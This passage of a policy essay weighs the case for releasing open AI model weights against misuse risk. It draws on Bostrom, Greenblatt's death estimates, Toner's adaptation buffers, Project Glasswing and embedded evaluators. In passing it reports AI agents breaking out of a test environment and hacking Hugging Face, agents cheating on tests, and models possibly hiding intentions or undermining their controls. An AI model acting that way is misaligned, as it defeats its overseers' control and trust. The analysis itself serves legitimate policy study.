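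A slowdown could also concentrate power. If leading companies agree not to outpace one another, they may also agree on terms that keep newcomers out. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law as one of the difficulties.

### When publication helps defenders

Research that helps attackers can also help the people trying to stop them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains what determines which side gains more. Publication gives attackers little if they would have found the same knowledge anyway. It helps defenders most when they can use the knowledge, a good countermeasure exists, and that countermeasure can quickly reach everyone at risk.

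Software flaws often meet these conditions. Once a company knows about a flaw, it can write a fix and send it to millions of computers. Many security researchers therefore favor publishing flaws, often after giving the company time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same policy would suit their work. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, and no update can make everyone recognize a convincing fraud.

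Attackers may have the advantage even in computer security. Zhang points out that only one attack has to succeed, while defenders have to stop every one. Defenders are also reluctant to let unreliable AI make changes to important systems. Zhang cites an early poll of experts in which many thought AI might favor attackers, at least in the short term.

#### Many holders or few

When defense is weak, danger increases with the number of people who have a destructive capability. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for mass murder in a given year. With ten people, the chance that at least one does so that year is 0.1%. With 10,000 people, it is 63%.

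Altman argued in 2015 that good people with AI would together restrain the bad ones. That may work against fraud or hacking, where others can interrupt the attack or repair the damage, but it works much less well against a deadly virus, because the first release may start an epidemic before anyone responds.

The calculation assumes that everyone is equally dangerous and acts independently, but ten governments could do far more damage than 10,000 individuals, most of whom would lack the equipment to carry out an attack. Estimates of how many people open models might kill, such as one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, depend heavily on probabilities like these, which nobody knows well.

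#### What restriction can achieve

A company can refuse or disconnect only its own customers. FAR.AI expects attackers who fail with one model to try others, so everyone's safety depends partly on the least protected capable model that attackers can reach. By mid-2026 the US government had begun restricting several leading models. Besides the order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, it asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so it could assess the model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. These restrictions don't affect open models that people already have.

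They can still delay the spread of a new ability while only one or two companies have it. Defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had about five months to repair flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared. A similar delay would help less against biological weapons, because five months is little time to develop a vaccine or improve a country's hospitals.

Restrictions can also make misuse harder to see. A closed model that refuses too many requests encourages people to download an open one, and the closed model's developer can then no longer spot worrying patterns in their requests. But this is a better argument for widening access to closed models than for releasing weights, because nobody can monitor how people use open weights. It is also one reason for tiered release, in which a developer gives some users more access than others.

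The argument that defenders need the same tools as attackers is strongest where defenders are numerous and hard to identify. Volunteers and small companies maintain much of the world's software, and a developer that gives early access to selected organizations will miss most of them. Vaccine laboratories are fewer and easier to identify, so a developer can give them access to a powerful biological model without releasing it to everyone.

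## Weighing the check on power against the added danger

Releasing a model can weaken a monopolist but can also help someone build a weapon, so anyone deciding whether to release one needs a way to compare the two effects. As far as Bostrom knew in 2017, no academic work had directly addressed whether openness in AI was desirable on balance.

### Bostrom's ledger

Bostrom judged openness mainly by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people AI empowers to use it for the common good.

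| Effect of openness | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Existing techniques reach more users | Good in the near term |
| AI may advance faster | Good for people alive now, uncertain for future generations |
| A leader has less room to pause or to accept a safer but weaker system | Bad for control |
| Outsiders can work on the safety of the best systems | Good for control |
| A small group is less likely to monopolize AI | Good |
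| A single worldwide decision-making body is less likely | Possibly catastrophic |
| Many comparable AI systems exist at once | Unclear |

Outsiders would probably help safety more than performance, because developers get clear evidence of what their AI can do but can easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. But safety researchers already publish most of their work, so opening up the rest of AI research might speed it up more than it speeds up safety research, leaving less time to solve the control problem.

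Bostrom doubted that having many AI systems would keep them all in check. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and AI systems that compete with each other will not necessarily protect people. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

He concluded that whether the overall effect is good or bad depends on what one values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mostly about those now alive have a strong reason to want advanced AI soon, if it could greatly extend life. They also have a reason to want close competition, because it makes it more likely that many people share in the benefits. In an enormously rich future, getting a small share instead of none would matter far more to most people than getting a large share instead of a small one.

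People who give future generations equal weight will care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. Bostrom thought closer competition did more harm than good by that standard. He thought so even for the political problem alone, because the danger of a world that cannot coordinate seemed to outweigh the benefit of making monopoly less likely. He accepted that openness has the benefit of spreading power more evenly, but his analysis supports releasing research for that reason only under some values.

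Whether sharing does more good than harm also depends on what a developer shares. Bostrom considered it clearly good to share safety methods, as long as little else leaks out with them, and generally good to be open about a project's goals and who governs it. Announcing how capable AI has become helps society prepare but may intensify a race. He worried most about sharing scientific findings and source code, which are also what a trailing developer most needs to catch up.

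### A test for a single release

A simple test puts the leveling benefit and the added danger in the same units. A release helps if

fall in concentration risk × harm from concentration > sum over recipients of (added risk × harm)

Risk here means the probability of a disaster within a year, and harm can be measured in any common unit, such as lives lost. Other benefits of a release, such as better research or cheaper software, would go on the left-hand side.

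Suppose a developer is considering releasing a model to four recipients, and that every disaster would be equally harmful. The figures in this example are invented.

| Effect of the release | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Concentration of power | −0.5 |
| Three careful recipients, at 0.05 each | +0.15 |
| One careless recipient | +0.6 |

Because the harms are equal, only the risks matter. The release adds 0.75 points of risk through its four recipients and removes 0.5, so it fails the test. Without the careless recipient, it would add 0.15 points and pass easily.

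A developer can favor careful recipients only if it shares the model in a way that lets it exclude others. If it posts the weights for anyone to download, all four recipients get them, so the 0.15-point option isn't available. Knowing who is careless still helps the developer estimate the total risk and decide whether to release the model at all.

Some ways of spreading AI research exclude people for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are. A criminal without a data center can do little with a paper on how to train a very large model, but a careless company with thousands of chips can use it immediately. Tests of how often AI agents cheat suggest that there are such companies among both the leading developers and those behind them.

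Excluding the careless recipient may also reduce the benefit. If that recipient is the leader's strongest competitor, most of the 0.5-point fall in concentration risk may depend on it. The restricted release still passes if the other three recipients alone would lower concentration risk by more than 0.15 points. If they would lower it by only 0.1, no version passes, because the company best able to check the leader is also the most likely to cause a disaster.

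### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar comparison using real estimates instead of invented ones. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers released open-weight models that could give such help.

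Greenblatt estimated that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody released them and closed models had good safeguards. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, in which most years would have no major attack and a few might have tens of millions of deaths. He stressed that it was very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack and have the skill to carry it out.

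Most of the expected deaths came from pandemics. Greenblatt's example of a fairly lethal pandemic was COVID-19, which he said had killed about 30 million people, and he thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so those two numbers alone do not produce his estimate of 100,000. To reach it with pandemics of that size, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the figure he gave. Deadlier pandemics could make up the difference, and Greenblatt did expect a few extreme events to account for much of the total.

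Experience is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Even if the annual chance had risen by 0.33 percentage points, more than 99% of years would pass without such an additional pandemic.

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, counting the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, the ordinary economic benefits of open weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% over what closed models would achieve, and he doubted they were that large. On those grounds alone, he would have opposed release.

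The risk of an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems, changed his assessment. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and thought that takeover and other causes would kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation, or 1.6 billion of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Open models would therefore have to reduce this expected toll by only about one part in 16,000 for each year of release to offset 100,000 deaths.

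Greenblatt expected them to do so in two ways. Safety researchers outside the companies could retrain the models freely, examine their internal workings, and study versions that do not refuse requests. More people would also see what AI could do and take its dangers seriously. He judged that these benefits probably outweighed the deaths, but he called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and declined to campaign for such releases. He thought people mainly concerned about takeover should not campaign against the releases either.

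Because the required reduction is so small, Greenblatt's conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open models lower or raise the risk of takeover. He acknowledged that they could raise it by helping outsiders make AI more capable. If this harm exceeded the benefit to safety research by even 1/16,000 of the expected deaths from takeover, open models would cause about twice as many expected deaths as the pandemics alone.

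One reader doubted the benefit to research, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's full-size R1 and V3 and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If small models are enough for most safety research, developers could release those and hold back the largest, which become dangerous sooner. Removing biology from a small model's training data would also affect customers less, because those who needed it would use a larger model anyway. Others expected large open models to become more useful to researchers as the tools for studying them improved. Greenblatt himself said the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

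Greenblatt also mentioned that greater public awareness could make an AI-enabled coup less likely, and that open models might slow the largest companies by reducing their profits. But he treated these as side benefits and did not claim that followers would restrain leaders, so his conclusion is not evidence that diffusion checks anyone's power. In the test above, his main benefits would be separate terms on the left, and the fall in concentration risk would still need its own estimate.

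### Whether models have passed his thresholds

Greenblatt expected his view to reverse as models became more capable. He thought open weights would probably be harmful once models could do either of the following:

- significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast;
- copy themselves, adapt and keep running without human help.

He also thought release would be more clearly bad once models could greatly speed up developing new biological weapons. Apart from these thresholds, he objected to any release that would reveal major algorithmic advances unknown to the other leading developers, though in 2025 he thought companies leaked so much that this seldom mattered. Someone who wants to narrow the leader's advantage would especially want to publish those advances.

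#### AI research

In April 2026 Greenblatt still thought the effect on research was modest. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as productive but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He attributed perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to better algorithms. If AI sped up only that part, algorithms were improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as they would have without AI, which is below his threshold.

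By November the effect appeared much larger. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Models also improve because companies use more chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) therefore calculates that better algorithms must arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which is well above 1.5 times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

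The threshold could still be a little way off. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimates overall progress at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. At the low end, the same calculation puts algorithmic progress at 1.4 to 1.5 times the earlier pace. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

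This evidence is about a closed developer, whereas Greenblatt's threshold is for open models. Open models usually match closed ones after four to seven months. Counting from July 15, they would reach similar abilities between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. It may well take longer, because the leader does not sell access to everything it builds, and followers cannot distill a model without access to it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos.

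A follower with the same model weights but a tenth of Anthropic's chips could run far fewer copies and experiments, so it would also get less help from the model. A model might therefore pass Greenblatt's threshold inside Anthropic but almost nowhere else.

#### Independent survival and biology

The evidence on whether models can survive without human help is less direct. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that models could break out of a testing environment, but to survive independently, a model would also have to obtain computing power and go a long time without being shut down.

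In biology, models may have reached the level to which Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths applies, but not the level at which he would firmly oppose release. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. In his April essay, Greenblatt thought that the best models without safeguards would probably give serious help to would-be attackers with little training in biology but great skill at using AI. He thought that public models with safeguards had probably at most doubled the risk of bioterrorism, which was low to begin with.

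Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so Greenblatt's judgment about models without safeguards is the one that applies. The three-month lag that Raschka measured in December would put the best open model roughly level with the closed models of early September. If open models' knowledge of biology has kept pace with their general ability, the best of them now match or exceed most of the models Greenblatt had in mind in April. That assumption may not hold for models whose developers remove dangerous biology from the training data.

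### Trust in the leader

The invented example treated concentrated power and misuse as equally harmful, but people disagree about whether they are. Some expect a leading company to use its power fairly well, while others expect it to keep power permanently and abuse it.

People who accept the same risks can still reach different decisions if they disagree about how harmful concentrated power is compared with misuse. In the example, an unrestricted release passes if concentrated power is more than 1.5 times as harmful as misuse (0.75 ÷ 0.5). If it is less than 0.3 times as harmful (0.15 ÷ 0.5), even a release to careful recipients fails. Anyone whose estimate is between these values should support the release only if the developer can exclude the careless recipient. Two people's estimates could therefore differ by a factor of five and still lead to the same decision.

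Bostrom made the related point that people have less to fear from a small group capturing the future if they share its values. This makes leading developers poor judges of what to release. Bostrom also noted that most groups will think themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful whether or not they are. A company that believes this about itself will underestimate the harm of keeping its lead and overestimate the danger of helping a competitor.

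The leader may also change. Google led in 2017, OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in late 2026. Anyone who opposes diffusion because they trust the current leader is relying on that company to stay ahead and on its managers to keep their values. But with diffusion, nobody can choose which followers will benefit most from a public release.

### Harms that people can undo

Some harms can be noticed while there is still time to respond. Alexander, who criticized OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015, used this point to defend a more neutral position in August 2026. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argued that governments rarely make the sacrifices needed to prevent a disaster they have not yet seen but react strongly once one has begun, so political effort in advance makes sense only for dangers that leave no second chance.

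He thought an AI takeover would come without warning, because a very intelligent system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. By contrast, criminal hacking might cost billions of dollars, but governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. He expected a similar pattern with biological attacks. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one, and AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first small attack using AI would bring a strong response.

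Alexander acknowledged that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks happen at random, once every five years on average, and that models go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous in one year. The chance of at least one warning attack during that year is then only about 18%. Alexander expected AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make a warning more likely.

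A late ban could block the next release, but it also could not stop people from using models they had already downloaded. Other protections, such as having companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, would still reduce the danger. Greenblatt wanted developers of such models to campaign publicly for this kind of screening.

Some kinds of concentrated power are easier to reverse than others. A court can break up a company that charges too much, as eventually happened with Bell, but it could not remove a small group that had seized a government with an army of robots. The case for accepting some misuse to prevent concentration is therefore much stronger for coups than for high prices, although spreading AI research has a clearer effect on prices than on the risk of a coup.

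Uncertainty seems to favor waiting, since a developer can release a model later but can never take it back. Bostrom noted that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the other way, a project that starts out open gives up a valuable option. But the leading developer holds this option. If one company has become dangerously powerful in two years, it will decide whether to publish its own weights. A government could require it to publish, but only if the government were still strong enough to enforce the order.

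### What would have spread anyway

A release matters only to the extent that it changes what people can do. If another developer will publish an equally good model in three months, today's release only gives people those capabilities three months earlier. Over a year, that is a quarter of the effect the release would have if no other developer published such a model.

This applies to the benefits as well as the dangers. In the example, a quarter of the full effect is a 0.125-point fall in concentration risk and a 0.1875-point rise in other risks, so the release still fails. Developers who defend a release by saying that dangerous users would soon have had the same ability anyway should admit that honest followers would have had it too.

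The decision changes only when the alternative to release affects the benefit and the danger differently. If the careless recipient has already stolen a copy of the model, releasing it to everyone adds only the 0.15 points from the careful recipients, and the release passes. If the leader's main competitors were about to catch up on their own, the release would lose most of its benefit but would still give the careless recipient the model.

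Compared with the open models already available, Amazon's Ergo may add more benefit than danger. It is almost three months further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is. A criminal who wants the most capable open model can use K3.1 Pro, so Ergo probably adds little danger unless it is unusually good at some harmful task. It also does little to narrow the lead of the best closed developers. But American hospitals and government offices that will not use Chinese models like K3.1 Pro now have another supplier.

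Releasing a leader's best model would be very different, especially for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. If a leader released the weights of a model as good at hacking as its best, attackers could gain half a year or more, by Barry's estimate of the lag. The leader's competitors would also gain half a year, but they might gain far less from a release that matched existing open models at hacking and was better only at, for example, translation or mathematics.

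In OpenAI's early years, Alexander assumed that AI would consist mainly of algorithms, so anyone who obtained a leading system could become a leading developer. Training turned out to require so much computing power that most people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it. He finds this less frightening, but it also makes downloaded weights a weaker check on leading developers.

The effect of publishing research depends partly on when it is published. Bostrom suggested in 2017 that if very advanced AI was still far off, research from that time would have spread widely by the time it arrived, even if it wasn't published right away. A project could therefore be open at first, with little effect on the final race, and become secretive later. This argument has weakened as AI progress has sped up. A method published in December 2026 may still give someone an advantage when AI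 first does most AI research, if that happens within a year or two of that date.

Bostrom also saw that planning to close later would defeat one purpose of being open. A developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not committed to sharing advanced AI just by being open now. OpenAI, for example, went from encouraging publication to keeping o1's training method secret. Releasing weights is a firmer commitment than promising to publish, because later management cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, but it covers only a model that will soon be out of date.

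## Sharing access without releasing everything to everyone

A developer can share a model without immediately publishing its weights. It can let selected organizations use the model, sell only some of the model's results, publish the weights after a delay, or admit outside inspectors. Each arrangement excludes some people, so someone has to decide who gets access.

### Several institutions instead of one

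In its report on coups, Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is very high if only one person or organization can use a dangerous capability, but that if everyone can use it, so can terrorists and hostile states. It therefore recommends sharing such capabilities with several trusted institutions and having more than one of them monitor how the capabilities are used. Trying to withhold a capability from everybody is also risky, because whoever got around the restriction would be the only one to have it.

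How widely to share depends on the capability:

- Military research. Few people should be able to use AI that designs weapons, but several government bodies should oversee it.
- Hacking. Those who protect critical systems should have it first, and others later. Several parties should watch even this defensive work, since a dishonest defender could exploit a flaw instead of fixing it.
- AI research. Employees and auditors should have the newest tools, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.
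- Political strategy. Most of it should be public. If that would be too disruptive, auditors, board members, every political party and foreign governments should still have it.

Giving selected groups access to the newest models addresses a weakness of open models, which reach a political leader's opponents months late. An opposition party with this access would get advice as good as the president's. But the model would still run on the developer's machines, so the developer could cut the party off just when it needed help. The recipients may also be less independent than they look. If one party controls the army, the safety institute and the legislature, sharing a model with all three adds little protection against that party's leader.

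### Time for defenders to prepare

A developer may restrict a model only for a while. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when a dangerous capability appears in leading models and when it reaches models that anyone can get. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might help power companies improve their security, build the best models into common security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

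Toner prefers this to trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. At the rates in the Meek Models argument, it falls almost fourfold a year, so matching a model that cost $100 million to train would take less than $2 million three years later. A permanent ban would have to cover more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She does not apply the argument to limits on who can build the most advanced models, which still take enormous numbers of chips, or to the danger of an AI takeover.

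Defenders have about as long to prepare as followers take to catch up with the leader. Shortening that lag from six months to three would halve the leader's advantage but also halve the time defenders have to prepare. Sharing the leader's model with several institutions in the meantime eases this conflict, because those institutions don't have to wait for a follower to catch up.

Toner writes that a buffer can be lengthened if developers delay wide release or if researchers predict dangerous capabilities earlier. Earlier prediction is better for the balance of power, because a warning three months sooner would give defenders three more months without putting the followers further behind.

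A buffer can also be too short. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new dangers might also arrive at once.

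### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic put a buffer into practice by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

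The security case for restricting Mythos Preview was that anyone with the model could find serious software flaws and use them before the software's maintainers knew. The model had already found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

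#### Who had a head start

Anthropic widened access in stages, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries on June 2, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people each. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the recipients. Anthropic would not name the new participants, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not judge the selection.

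On August 21, business customers gained indirect access to the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the service, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

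GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with similar hacking ability, was available by August 21. The first partners had about four and a half months' head start, and those who joined in June had eleven weeks. Businesses that first used Mythos on August 21 had none, although they could already scan their code with weaker public models. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 was available in less than three, though it was only one model.

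The partners also found flaws faster than they could be fixed. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing them as the new bottleneck. A buffer protects only those who install the repairs before it ends. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by the security news site CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

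#### One company as judge

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) sets out the main objection to this arrangement. The two companies were deciding which defenders could use the best tools, and organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security firm that was turned down could lose business to one that got access. OpenAI had a similar program that gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

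Anthropic's own figures support part of the objection. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organizations had access in June. Choosing partners by how many people an attack would hurt is reasonable, but it favors organizations that are already large. Three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power were partners from the start. Anthropic could also profit from the restriction. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Claude Fable 5.

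At first, the partners also had to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reports that some partners had asked for this rule because they feared revealing flaws or becoming targets. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent dangers. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, as long as they allowed time for repairs. Banks with access were passing findings to smaller banks that lacked it.

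Glasswing's partners depend on Anthropic for access to the model, but Anthropic cannot withdraw the security repairs the project has produced. Once a software maintainer repairs a flaw, nobody can exploit it, including Anthropic. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work. That would answer the objection more fully, but in October defenders were still applying to Anthropic.

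#### Washington takes over part of the decision

In June the US government began making some of these choices itself, with an export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the demonstration found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

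On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 approved American institutions use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions.

When the government is involved, a company no longer decides alone, but the decision can fall to a few officials instead. That limits the company's power while increasing the power of the head of state the officials work for. Forethought would advise involving the legislature and independent auditors as well.

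### Release according to tested risk

Developers of open-weight models can test each model before deciding how to release it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that most models stay open to everyone. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, which lets them experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

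Researchers who have the weights can study a model even if its developer dislikes their findings, but each copy could leak. If 200 research groups each had an independent 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. With ten groups it would be about 10%. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but the developer can see what researchers do there and can shut them out. The same is true when a closed developer invites testers. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods, but they need its permission.

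Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from Zhipu AI and the AI safety organization Concordia AI, offer a more detailed plan in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They advise developers to test a model before release by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could make it, and then to place it in one of three zones. Developers can publish a model in the green zone. They should release a yellow-zone model in stages, to vetted users or through an online service, and hold back a red-zone model.

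The thresholds for open models are lower than for closed ones, because an ability that is acceptable behind a company's safeguards may be too dangerous in a model anyone can download. The largest models are hard to modify, but this offers limited protection because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered weights for everyone else.

The zone also depends on how well society can withstand misuse. Better computer security or DNA screening could move a model from yellow to green, so defenders' work during an adaptation buffer can make a later open release acceptable. Zhipu AI says it followed a similar order with GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access and launched an online service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If accurate, this suggests that followers can also use staged release.

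The framework covers danger in much more detail than power. It lists the spread of power among the benefits of open weights and calls for developers to weigh benefits against added risk, but gives no way to measure a leader's advantage. It also reserves the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, so the models that would do most to reduce the leaders' advantage would probably face the longest delays.

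Competition can also defeat a tiered system. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general ability than Claude Opus 4, the subject of Anthropic's 2025 warning about weapons of mass destruction. R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but nobody could tell because the two companies had not run the same danger tests and there was no common standard. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop shared thresholds. They also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

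### Openness about safety and plans

A developer can explain how it controls its models without sharing the models themselves. Forethought wants companies to disclose:

- what their models can do, even if they use them only internally;
- who uses the models, for what and with how much computing power;
- the rules they train models to follow;
- their safeguards against a coup.

If full publication would help attackers, companies should still give the details to many employees, government officials, auditors and legislators from every major party. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent outsiders if someone asks them for help with a coup.

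A company can sometimes commit to an account before it is safe to publish. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, many of the software flaws had not yet been fixed. For these it published hashes, short codes computed from the full descriptions. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the text.

This kind of openness makes secret misconduct harder and gives careless developers little to copy, but it does nothing to help developers who are behind catch up. A legislator who learns that a company has an extremely capable private model can ask questions or propose a law, but has no model to use in response. A company can also publish an incomplete or misleading account if no one can check it.

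### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can do some of that checking. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. They can also depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the model alone would miss.

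Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have Anthropic equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

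METR had less freedom under an earlier arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. When an evaluator sees more confidential information, there is more that the company will want to remove. Anthropic gave METR much more information for the later study of AI research at the company, but then made heavy cuts.

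METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Readers therefore knew what they had to take on trust, though they could not check the reasoning themselves.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on November 16 with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each organization has an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

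According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may tell the public what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior.

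NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the pilots did not meet the pledge.

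#### Oversight without an independent capability

Even full access for evaluators would restrain a company only if other people acted on the findings. If an evaluator discovered that an executive was using an unreleased model to plan a political campaign, the evaluator could warn the public, but the warning would not give the other candidates a comparable model. Evaluators also lose access to the model when their agreement ends, though they keep what they have learned. By contrast, people who download a model can keep it, but they learn nothing from it about the leading companies' conduct.

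Evaluators also have to look for the right kind of misconduct. Apollo's pilot is about models that resist their developer's control. But in Forethought's scenarios, a model may be dangerous because it obeys the chief executive, and a test for disobedience would not reveal that.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who gets what | Who decides | Whose power it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
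| Sharing with several institutions | Auditors, legislators and others use the newest models | Developer or government | Executives and heads of state | One leader controls the recipients or cuts them off |
| Controlled research access | Vetted researchers get weights or a sandbox | Developer | Developers who make false claims | Copies leak, or the developer ends access |
| Delayed release | Defenders get a model first, others later | Developer, sometimes with government | Attackers at first, the leader later | Followers catch up before defenders are ready |
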